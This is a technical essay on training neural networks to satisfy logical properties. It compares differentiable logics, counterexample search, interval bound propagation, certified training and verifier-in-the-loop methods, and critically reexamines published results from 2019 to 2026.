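*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from regions around training images to boxes that limit each input separately. Boxes suit controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities such as distance, speed and angle. The ten standard properties of ACAS Xu limit their inputs this way. Joining two such conditions with "or" gives two boxes. Their union is usually not convex, but a program can search each box in turn.

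### Two forms of counterexample search

In step 3, DL2 minimises the loss of the negation of φ. It could instead maximise the loss of φ itself. Either search would find a counterexample whenever one exists if the logic were exact and the optimiser perfect, but the two behave very differently with gradient steps because a DL2 loss is flat wherever its formula is true.

In the example, the loss of φ is max(−y, 0). At x = 0.62 the output is 0.3, so this loss and its slope are both zero, and a search that maximizes it does not move. The loss of the negation is max(y, 0), ignoring DL2's extra constant at equality. At the same point this loss is 0.3 and its slope is −10, so a search that minimizes it reaches a counterexample in one step. The search on φ succeeds only if it starts between 0.65 and 0.75, where φ is already violated, while the search on the negation succeeds from anywhere between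 0.6 and 0.8. With 20 random starts, the search on φ has a 64% chance of success and the search on the negation has an 88% chance.

Neither search makes progress from x = 0, because the network's output is itself flat there. Minimising the negated loss removes only the flatness that the logic adds.

The advantage reverses once the search has found a violation, because the loss of the negated formula is then flat and the search stops. A search on φ would go on to a worse violation. Signed losses have a slope on both sides:

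| Search | Where φ holds | Where φ fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the DL2 loss of φ | no direction | moves to worse violations |
| Minimise the DL2 loss of "not φ" | moves towards a violation | no direction |
| Maximise a signed loss of φ | moves towards a violation | moves to worse violations |

The table describes single comparisons. For the ranking rule with ten classes, "not φ" is an "or" of nine comparisons, so DL2's search minimises the product of the correct class's nine leads over its rivals. The gradient of this product weights each lead in inverse proportion to its size, so a rival that trails by 1 counts four times as much as one that trails by 4. The search therefore concentrates on the rivals closest to overtaking the correct class, which seems sensible.

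So a comparison between logics depends on which search the experimenters ran. The 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues maximises the loss of the formula itself, as does the earlier library it extends. They do the same in their May 2026 paper for every logic they test. Based on that paper's description, its experiments never ran DL2 with the search that DL2's designers gave it.

This affects training as well as testing. If the search starts where φ holds and can't move, it returns an input with zero loss and zero gradient, so the logical term contributes nothing to the network's training in that round.

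### The 2019 results

Fischer and colleagues reported very large gains on rules that cover whole neighbourhoods. Compliance in the table is what they call constraint accuracy. Each pair of figures compares training on cross-entropy alone with training that adds DL2.

| Rule | Data | Compliance (%) | Prediction accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Handwritten digits | 0.00 → 99.96 | 99.56 → 99.60 |
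| Robustness | Clothing | 0.00 → 99.91 | 92.56 → 92.93 |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 99.95 | 92.18 → 92.18 |
| Limited rate of change | Handwritten digits | 0.00 → 100.00 | 99.62 → 99.56 |
| Limited rate of change | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 99.55 | 92.11 → 92.05 |
| Car closer to truck than to dog, and similar rules | CIFAR-10 | 50.47 → 99.42 | 91.89 → 88.99 |

They used no verifier. They don't state exactly how they measured compliance with the quantified rules, but without a verifier, compliance can only mean that a search found no counterexample. During training, that search took 50 gradient steps for the robustness rule on digits and clothing, and only 7 on CIFAR-10. From the last 25 epochs of each run, they also picked the network with the highest product of compliance and accuracy, which favours networks whose counterexamples the search happened to miss. Training made counterexamples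 much harder to find by this method, but the figures don't show how many remained.

The robustness figures are hard to take literally for another reason. The rule requires the log-probability of the correct label to exceed a threshold, which the paper gives as 0.52, but a log-probability can't be above zero. If 0.52 is instead a probability, the network breaks the rule on every image it misclassifies, even with the pixels unchanged, because the correct label then has a probability of at most one half. The network classifies 92.18% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so compliance could be no higher than that. The reported 99.95% therefore implies a weaker rule, different sets of images for the two figures, or an evaluation that missed violations on the unchanged images.

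The radius of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, raises a similar doubt. Any photograph whose pixels all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 has the same uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, in its neighbourhood. No network can give two different labels more than half the probability each on that image, so two such photographs from different classes can't both satisfy the rule.

### Attack and proof compared in 2026

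In their May 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues ran both a search and a verifier on the same trained networks. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and their own photographs of dice, and trained each configuration with five random seeds. For the search, they used AutoPGD, a version of the PGD attack that depends less on hand-picked settings. They ran the verifier, Marabou, on a fixed random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per region.

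For each region, Marabou proves the rule, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. The paper reports the percentages of regions proved and timed out, and the counterexample percentage is the remainder. The clothing rule divides the classes into clothing and footwear, and requires the correct class to score at least as high as every class in the other group. All figures in the table are mean percentages over the five runs.

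| Rule and radius | Logic in training | Passes attack with its own loss | Passes attack with QLL's loss | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear, r = 0.1 | none | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 79.2 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| Correct digit ranks first, r = 0.2 | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
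| | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |

A zero loss on the tested inputs does not show that the property holds on all inputs, and Gödel logic gives the clearest example. The search with Gödel logic found no counterexample near 94.7% of the digits, yet Marabou did not prove the rule around any of them. Timeouts left only 0.4% of regions undecided, so nearly every region contained a counterexample, and the search missed most of these.

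The loss that guided the search was at fault. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with QLL's loss, which still has a slope where the rule holds, only 0.3% of the images passed. The results for random inputs also support this explanation. In the networks trained with Gödel logic, 4.7% of random points in the regions violated the rule, and the attack with Gödel's loss found violations near 5.3% of the images. We would expect about that rate from a search that hardly moves from a random starting point. The other three fuzzy logics show the same pattern.

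For DL2 on the clothing rule, the 99.8% is also far too high, but part of the gap to 31.0% is uncertainty. Marabou refuted the rule in 32.4% of regions and ran out of time in the other 36.6%. The attack with QLL's loss found counterexamples near 38.2% of the test images, more than Marabou refuted. If the subset resembles the whole test set, some of the undecided regions must therefore contain violations, and the true compliance rate lies between 31.0% and 61.8%. The same reasoning puts QLL's rate between 87.2% and 99.0% on this rule and between 46.0% and 67.7% on the digit rule.

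An attack with QLL's loss might be especially weak against networks trained against the same attack. We see no sign of this for the two rules in the table, where Marabou refuted no more regions of the networks trained with QLL than the attack did. On dice, however, Marabou found violations that the attack missed. For a rule that forbids the network to predict two opposite faces together, the attack found counterexamples near 4.7% of the test images in the networks trained with QLL at p = 5, while Marabou refuted the rule in 27.9% of regions. For the stricter rule that requires exactly one face of each opposite pair, the figures are 50.3% and 79.4%. The attack also misses violations in networks trained without any logic, where it found counterexamples to the clothing rule near 64.2% of images, while Marabou refuted the rule in 79.2% of regions.

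Two of the ten classes, trousers and bags, belong to neither group, so the clothing rule holds automatically for their images, and these count as successes. The networks trained without logic had a proof rate of 19.0% in every run, probably because trousers and bags make up 19% of the subset and Marabou proved the rule around no other image. If so, the proof rates for the images to which the rule applies are about 15% for DL2 and 84% for QLL, a larger difference than in the table.

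The share of regions in which a property can be proved depends heavily on their radius. When Flinkow and colleagues ran Marabou on regions half as wide, it proved the clothing rule in 85.6% of regions for DL2 and 99.8% for QLL. On the digit rule, halving the radius raised the share from 46.0% to 88.2% for QLL but left it at zero for Gödel logic.

### Which QLL figure to quote

The 2026 paper gives QLL's proof rate on the clothing rule as 97.4% in its introduction and 87.2% in its main results table. Both figures are correct, but the appendix shows that the first is for a hardness of p = 1 and the second for p = 5, with the same rule, data and radius. The networks with p = 1 were 84.4% accurate and those with p = 5 were 85.2% accurate, compared with 86.9% for networks trained with DL2.

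For a comparison with DL2, 87.2% is the safer number. QLL's 97.4% is the best result from four settings of a parameter, whereas DL2 has no such parameter and was tried only once. QLL ranks higher with either number, because even the lowest of its four results is 56 points above DL2's.

### How far the 2026 comparison carries

Results vary widely between runs. On the clothing rule, the standard deviation of the proof rate is 19.0 points for DL2 and 12.3 for QLL. With five runs each, the 56-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker on the digit rule, where QLL leads by about 2.5 standard errors. DL2's mean there is 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points, as would happen if one run scored 49%, another 3% and the other three 0%, in which case the mean would describe none of the runs well.

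The paper's main claim is also broader than its results. Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL gives substantially higher proof rates than any competing logic on every constraint in their main list. On the rule that the correct logit must stay above a threshold, QLL and STL had identical results, 93.4% for digits and 99.0% for clothing, because the two logics give a single comparison the same loss. On the dice rule that forbids opposite faces together, STL reached 82.4% at its best setting and QLL reached 82.9%. At the setting of 5, which the main table uses for both logics, STL was ahead. On the stricter dice rule, QLL led STL by 14.7% to 10.6%, but the standard deviations were about 10 points and there were only 68 test images.

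The networks are tiny. Those for digits and clothing have two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two ordinary layers. Fischer and colleagues had used six convolutional layers with up to 128 channels for the same data, and a much larger standard network for CIFAR-10. Flinkow and colleagues deliberately kept their networks small because verification is slow. Even at this size, it took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training. They call their experiments purely demonstrative and say that they don't reflect real-world applications. Larger networks would probably produce more timeouts, which would make the proof rate a less informative measure of how often the rule holds.

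The people who ran the comparison also designed the logic that performed best in it. They published their code and used the same training settings for every logic, which limits how much they could favour their own. But the search, which was also the same for every logic, still favours signed losses.

No unconnected group appears to have published a comparison in 2025 or 2026. The 2025 framework shares three authors with the 2026 paper. In February 2026, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, which shares one author with the 2026 paper, still called it unclear which logic suits this kind of training best. An outside group could start by training networks with DL2's own search and then running a verifier on them, an experiment that neither the 2019 nor the 2026 paper contains.

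## How can a loss be made to prove a property over a whole input region?

A search for counterexamples gives only a lower bound on the largest loss in a region, but a proof needs an upper bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an upper bound quickly. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) say in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that it takes about as much computation as two runs of the network.

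### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

IBP starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. Two rules cover most networks:

- **Weighted sums.** The lowest possible value takes the lower end of every term with a positive weight and the upper end of every term with a negative weight. The highest possible value does the opposite.
- **Increasing functions.** The function is applied to both ends of the range. The usual example is relu(u) = max(u, 0), the same formula as the hinge.

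Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, illustrate the method with a network that tells a car whether to report or ignore a nearby object. Its inputs are the speed v at which the object approaches and the object's angle t. The network computes

p₁ = v + 0.5t and p₂ = v − t,

q₁ = relu(p₁) and q₂ = relu(p₂),

y₁ = q₁ − q₂ (report) and y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂ (ignore).

The car must not ignore objects in front of it that are stationary or coming closer. As a formula, y₁ > y₂ for every v from 0 to 5 and every t from 0.5 to 2.5. The ranges are:

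| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 |
| p₂ | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| q₁ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| q₂ | 0 | 4.5 |
| y₁ | 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25 | 6.25 − 0 = 6.25 |
| y₂ | 0.125 + 0 = 0.125 | 3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625 |

For every input in the region, the network's output lies inside these ranges. The input values lie inside their ranges by assumption, and if one layer's values lie inside theirs, the two rules ensure that the next layer's values do too.

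### Applying the logical loss to the worst values

Write low(a) and high(a) for the ends of the range of a term a. The region loss of a strict atom uses the least favourable end on each side:

L_R(b > a) = max(high(a) − low(b) + ε, 0).

Non-strict atoms use the same formula without ε. Once every "not" has been pushed into an atom, DL2's sum and product combine the atoms' losses as before.

The region loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss at every input x in the region. The proof is another induction:

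- **Atoms.** At x, a is at most high(a) and b is at least low(b), so a − b is at most high(a) − low(b). The hinge preserves this order.
- **"And" and "or".** The losses are never negative, so raising one of them can't lower a sum or a product.

If the region loss is zero, the ordinary loss is zero at every x in the region, so the formula is true at each x by the soundness theorem for a single input. Similarly, with a margin on every atom, a region loss below the formula's threshold proves the rule throughout the region.

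The maximum and minimum would work too, and so would QLL's soft connectives with the cut-offs derived earlier. The "and" that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for STL can fall in value when one part improves, so applying it to the worst values doesn't bound its value. A positive result still gives the correct verdict, because the sign of this "and" always matches that of the minimum.

In the earlier one-weight network, with output y = θ − max(1 − 10 · |x − 0.7|, 0) and the rule y ≥ 0 for every x from −1 to 1, the search missed a violation at θ = 0.8. Interval arithmetic bounds |x − 0.7| between 0 and 1.7, the max term between 0 and 1, and y between θ − 1 and θ. The region loss is therefore max(1 − θ, 0), which is 0.2 at θ = 0.8. Two more steps of size 0.1 bring θ to 1 and the region loss to zero, which proves the rule for all x in the range.

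### True properties with a positive region loss

The guarantee is again one-way, because the region loss can be positive even when the property holds at every input. For example, a network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) for x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0, so it satisfies "output ≤ 0.5". Each term has the range [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives the difference the range [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The region loss is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

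IBP overestimates the loss because it treats the two terms as independent, although they always have the same value. The car example has the same problem. With ε = 0.1, the region loss of y₁ > y₂ is 7.625 + 4.25 + 0.1 = 11.975. But y₁ can be as low as −4.25 only if q₁ is 0.25, and y₂ can be as high as 7.625 only if q₁ is 6.25. The largest actual loss is 6.475, at v = 5 and t = 0.5.

Gowal and colleagues reduce this error by subtracting the two outputs before bounding them. Here y₂ − y₁ = 2q₂ − 0.5q₁, which is at most 9 − 0.125 = 8.875, so the region loss falls to 8.975. This removes only the error introduced in the last layer.

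A formula with "or" can have a positive region loss even when it is true throughout the region and every range is exact. For example, if the output is y = x on [0, 1], the formula "y ≤ 0.5 or y ≥ 0.5" is true everywhere. The worst input for the first atom is 1 and the worst for the second is 0, so each has a loss of 0.5 and their product, the region loss, is 0.25. The region loss for an "or" is zero only if a single part holds throughout the region. The controller rule can therefore have a positive loss if one command beats the forbidden one in half of the region and another command beats it in the other half.

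Training can reduce the looseness by changing the weights. If both terms of the first example share an adjustable weight a, the network computes a · relu(x) − a · relu(x). Its output is still 0, but its interval is [−a, a], and gradient descent brings the region loss to zero by lowering a to 0.5. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt this way during training, until their bounds are much tighter than an ordinary network's. But most weight changes also alter what a network computes, which is probably part of why such training reduces accuracy.

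### How looseness and the margin add up

A loss inside the margin band is positive because of ε, and it would be positive even if we knew the output exactly. Looseness comes from not knowing the output exactly, and it affects non-strict comparisons too. For the property "y < c", let M be the highest output in the region and M + g the computed upper bound. Then

region loss = max(M + g − c + ε, 0).

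The loss is zero only if the worst input satisfies the comparison by at least g + ε. In the example, M = 0 and c = 0.5, and splitting [0, 1] into equal pieces shrinks g:

| Pieces | g | Loss of "output ≤ 0.5" | Loss of "output < 0.5", ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Each column gives the largest loss among the pieces. With one piece, the loose bounds alone make the loss positive, and the margin adds another 0.1. Tighter bounds would help in that case, but a smaller ε would not help much.

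After training, an engineer can drop the margin ε and check whether the computed bound is below c, as in the direct check at a single input. This removes the effect of ε but not the effect of g, and the check must still allow for rounding.

Lin and colleagues also leave out the margin during training. Their loss for y₁ > y₂ is the distance to the line y₁ = y₂, or max((y₂ − y₁)/√2, 0). A loss of zero proves only y₁ ≥ y₂, not the strict inequality as they state, because this is a scaled version of the plain hinge, which accepts ties. Adding a positive ε inside the max would make zero loss prove the strict version.

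### Splitting the region

If a rule holds on every piece of a region, it holds on the whole region, so splitting the region keeps the proof valid. Lin and colleagues split the region in the car example into four quarters by halving both input ranges. The bound on y₂ − y₁ was 11.875 for the whole region but ranges from 3.125 to 9.125 across the quarters, so the original bound was loose by at least 2.75.

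Their system, ART, uses the region loss to choose which pieces to split, and alternates these splits with gradient steps that lower the loss. In the example, the largest loss reached zero after 11 iterations, when the region had 76 pieces. ART accepts any combination of linear inequalities over the outputs using "and", "or" and "not", as long as the inputs lie in a box. Lin and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu and to a collision detection dataset, and report that it produced provably correct networks with little drop in accuracy.

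The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every range once gives 4 pieces for two inputs and 32 for five. For an image, it gives as many pieces as a grid with two values per pixel, which is too many to check. A program can save work by dividing only the inputs that matter most, but splitting still suits controllers much better than image classifiers. Splitting also can't prove some true properties. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) always satisfies "output ≤ 0", but the upper bound computed on each piece equals the piece's width, so no finite number of pieces proves it.

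Verifiers for larger networks usually split on neurons instead. A relu is linear on either side of zero, so a neuron whose input range includes zero gives two cases. In the car example, only p₂ has such a range. If p₂ is negative, the difference y₂ − y₁ is −0.5v − 0.25t, which is at most −0.125. If p₂ is positive, the difference is 1.5v − 2.25t, which is at most 6.375. These two cases give the exact maximum, provided the program keeps the linear formulas and not just the ranges. Each additional neuron whose range includes zero can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network.

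### Certified training

Training on guaranteed bounds is called certified training. Gowal and colleagues trace the idea to several groups, including Mirman and colleagues, whose 2018 system DiffAI encloses all possible neuron values in geometric shapes and carries those shapes through the network. Intervals are the simplest such shape, and Gowal and colleagues argued that more precise ones were unnecessary if training was set up well.

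One method uses cross-entropy instead of a logical loss. For each image, it sets the correct class's logit to its lower bound over the region and every other logit to its upper bound, then computes cross-entropy on these worst-case logits. This loss never reaches zero, but if it is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct class has more than half of the probability even in the worst case. Its lower bound then exceeds every other class's upper bound, so the strict ranking rule holds throughout the region.

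Their specification is non-strict, so it allows ties. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) instead requires the lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class to be above zero, which rules out ties. Neither specification needs a margin, because the test uses the bound itself rather than whether a loss is zero.

Because the bounds are very loose at first, Gowal and colleagues start with only the prediction loss and a radius of zero, then gradually raise both the radius and the weight of the bound-based loss. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes another remedy, CROWN-IBP, which mixes in tighter bounds early on because the loose ones make training unstable.

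On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reduced the verified error from 78.22% to 67.96%. Verified error is the share of images that the network misclassifies or for which a verifier fails to prove that no allowed change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the remainder, here 32.04%. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its verified error at a radius of 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

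Newer methods combine bounds with attacks. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box inside the region, placed around an input found by PGD. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the attacked input and the loss computed from the bounds. Adding attacks weakens what the training loss proves. In SABR, good worst-case logits prove the property only on the smaller box. In MTL-IBP with weight w on the bound loss, the total loss proves the property only if it is below w · ln 2, which is about 0.007 when w = 0.01. Both methods therefore leave the proof to a verifier that runs after training.

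In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the main methods with the same search procedure and budget. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Where they list two settings for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Plain IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
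| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 98.75 / 93.55 | 98.66 / 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Combining bounds with attacks gives a large gain at the small radii. At 8/255, plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the three, only about three points above the 2018 result. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

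Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is usual in the field. When they used separate validation images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. The proofs also take a long time. Verifying the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, but the set of best trade-offs was the same.

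De Palma's experiments show that a network can resist attacks on far more images than a verifier can certify. He trained a CIFAR-10 network only on attacked images at a radius of 2/255. Its accuracy was 88.23%, and 73.26% under a strong set of attacks, but the verifier certified just 1.2% of the first 500 images with a limit of 600 seconds each. For most of the others, whether a counterexample exists is probably still unknown.

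He then used such networks as teachers. A second network trains on a mixture of attacks and bounds, with an extra loss term that pulls the inputs to its last layer towards the teacher's. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. Another SABR setting from Kaulen and colleagues reached 81.96% and 64.11% at 2/255 without a teacher, so careful tuning may do about as well.

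### Alternating training with a verifier

An engineer can also train normally, run a verifier, and retrain on any counterexamples it finds, instead of putting bounds into the loss. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) automate this loop in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*. When verification fails, the verifier returns counterexamples, which are inputs that break the specification. Ouroboros gives them correct labels, adds them to the training data and starts another round.

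One of their applications is a database index, in which a network predicts where a key is stored. For every possible key between two neighbouring stored keys, the prediction must lie within a fixed error of the right place. Training data can't cover all possible keys, but a verifier can check the whole interval between two stored ones.

Ouroboros handles three kinds of specification:

- **Ranges.** Every input in a box must give an output in a given range. The limits are non-strict.
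- **Monotonicity.** The output must never fall as a chosen input rises. The program computes bounds on the slope and accepts a lower bound of zero, so a flat function passes.
- **Probability.** The range condition must hold on more than a given share of the region, such as 95%. The program splits the region and adds up the pieces it has proved. The definition says "more than", but the printed algorithm accepts as soon as the proved share equals the target.

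When the loop ends, the verifier has proved the whole specification, whatever the training loss was. But the loop may never end, because fixing one counterexample can create another. The loop is also subject to the verifier's limits on network size and strict comparisons.

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on an index with 145,000 keys. Their loop produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training with a bound-based penalty had not finished after 24. This is a single comparison, and they wrote the penalty themselves. They also note that their applications usually have fewer than a dozen inputs, which makes useful counterexamples easy to find. The result is therefore weak evidence for how the two approaches compare on images.

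*Trainify* applies a similar loop to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. It trains on a finite set of coarse groups of states, which are quick to verify, and splits them into finer groups when verification fails. Like ART, it splits the region inside the loop.

Vehicle supports a looser version of the cycle, which Flinkow and colleagues describe as training on a formula, trying to verify the same formula, and retraining if that fails. Using one formula for both steps means that training and verification target the same property, except for differences caused by the margin and by how the verifier treats strict comparisons. Vehicle accepts a wider range of specifications than Ouroboros in one respect, because users can write arbitrary combinations of comparisons, but the verifier must still be able to handle the resulting queries.

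Vehicle also addresses a problem that the bounds above do not. Engineers think in metres and degrees, while a network usually receives rescaled numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this the embedding gap and argues that the specification language should include the conversion in both directions. Vehicle does this, and can export the verified property to Agda, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. *Vehicle* uses this kind of link to prove that a simulated car with a neural controller behaves correctly as a whole, though the paper calls this a toy scenario.

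### Building the constraint into the network

The remaining approach changes the network so that it cannot break the rule. Suppose a classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and predicts every label that scores above 0.5. To enforce "every shark is a fish", a final layer can replace the fish score with the larger of the fish and shark scores. Then, if shark scores above 0.5, fish does too. This is true for every input and every setting of the weights, so no search or verifier is needed.

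A similar layer can enforce the controller rule. Let m be the highest score among the other commands. Whenever the input lies in R, the layer replaces the forbidden command's score z_b with

min(z_b, m − ε).

The forbidden command then always trails by at least ε, so the strict inequality holds. With ε = 0, the layer would allow ties. The layer does not affect a network that already satisfies the rule by a wider gap, and ε only has to be larger than the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a tie can still occur if m is very large, since 10,000,000 − 0.1 rounds to 10,000,000.

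Published layers differ in the rules they accept. The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues describes C-HMCNN, which enforces hierarchies such as the one for sharks and fish, and another model that adds exclusions such as "a shark is not a trout". A later layer accepts rules with several labels in the condition if the set of rules is stratified, which roughly means that no label depends on its own negation. Flinkow and colleagues list more recent layers, two of which (DRL and PAL) extend the idea to constraints whose solutions don't form a convex set.

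Wei and colleagues object to override rules, a cruder version of these layers in which an output is corrected after the network has produced it. Such rules slow the system down, have to be kept consistent with the network, and can't express some requirements, such as that a scheduler must never leave a job waiting forever. The first two objections are weaker against a layer that is part of the network during training, but the third still applies.

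A layer also requires information about when its rule applies. The ranking rule refers to the correct class, which is not given to the network at inference time, so no output layer can enforce it.

Robustness can be built in indirectly by restricting every layer so that no logit can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. De Palma notes that networks of this kind do better than bound-based training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One run of such a network is enough for a proof. Within radius r, the correct logit can fall by at most r and a rival can rise by at most r, so a lead of more than 2r at the original image proves the strict ranking rule throughout the region. At r = 8/255, the lead has to exceed about 0.063. Training can't reach that lead simply by scaling up all the logits, because the restriction on the layers limits how quickly the logits can change with the input.
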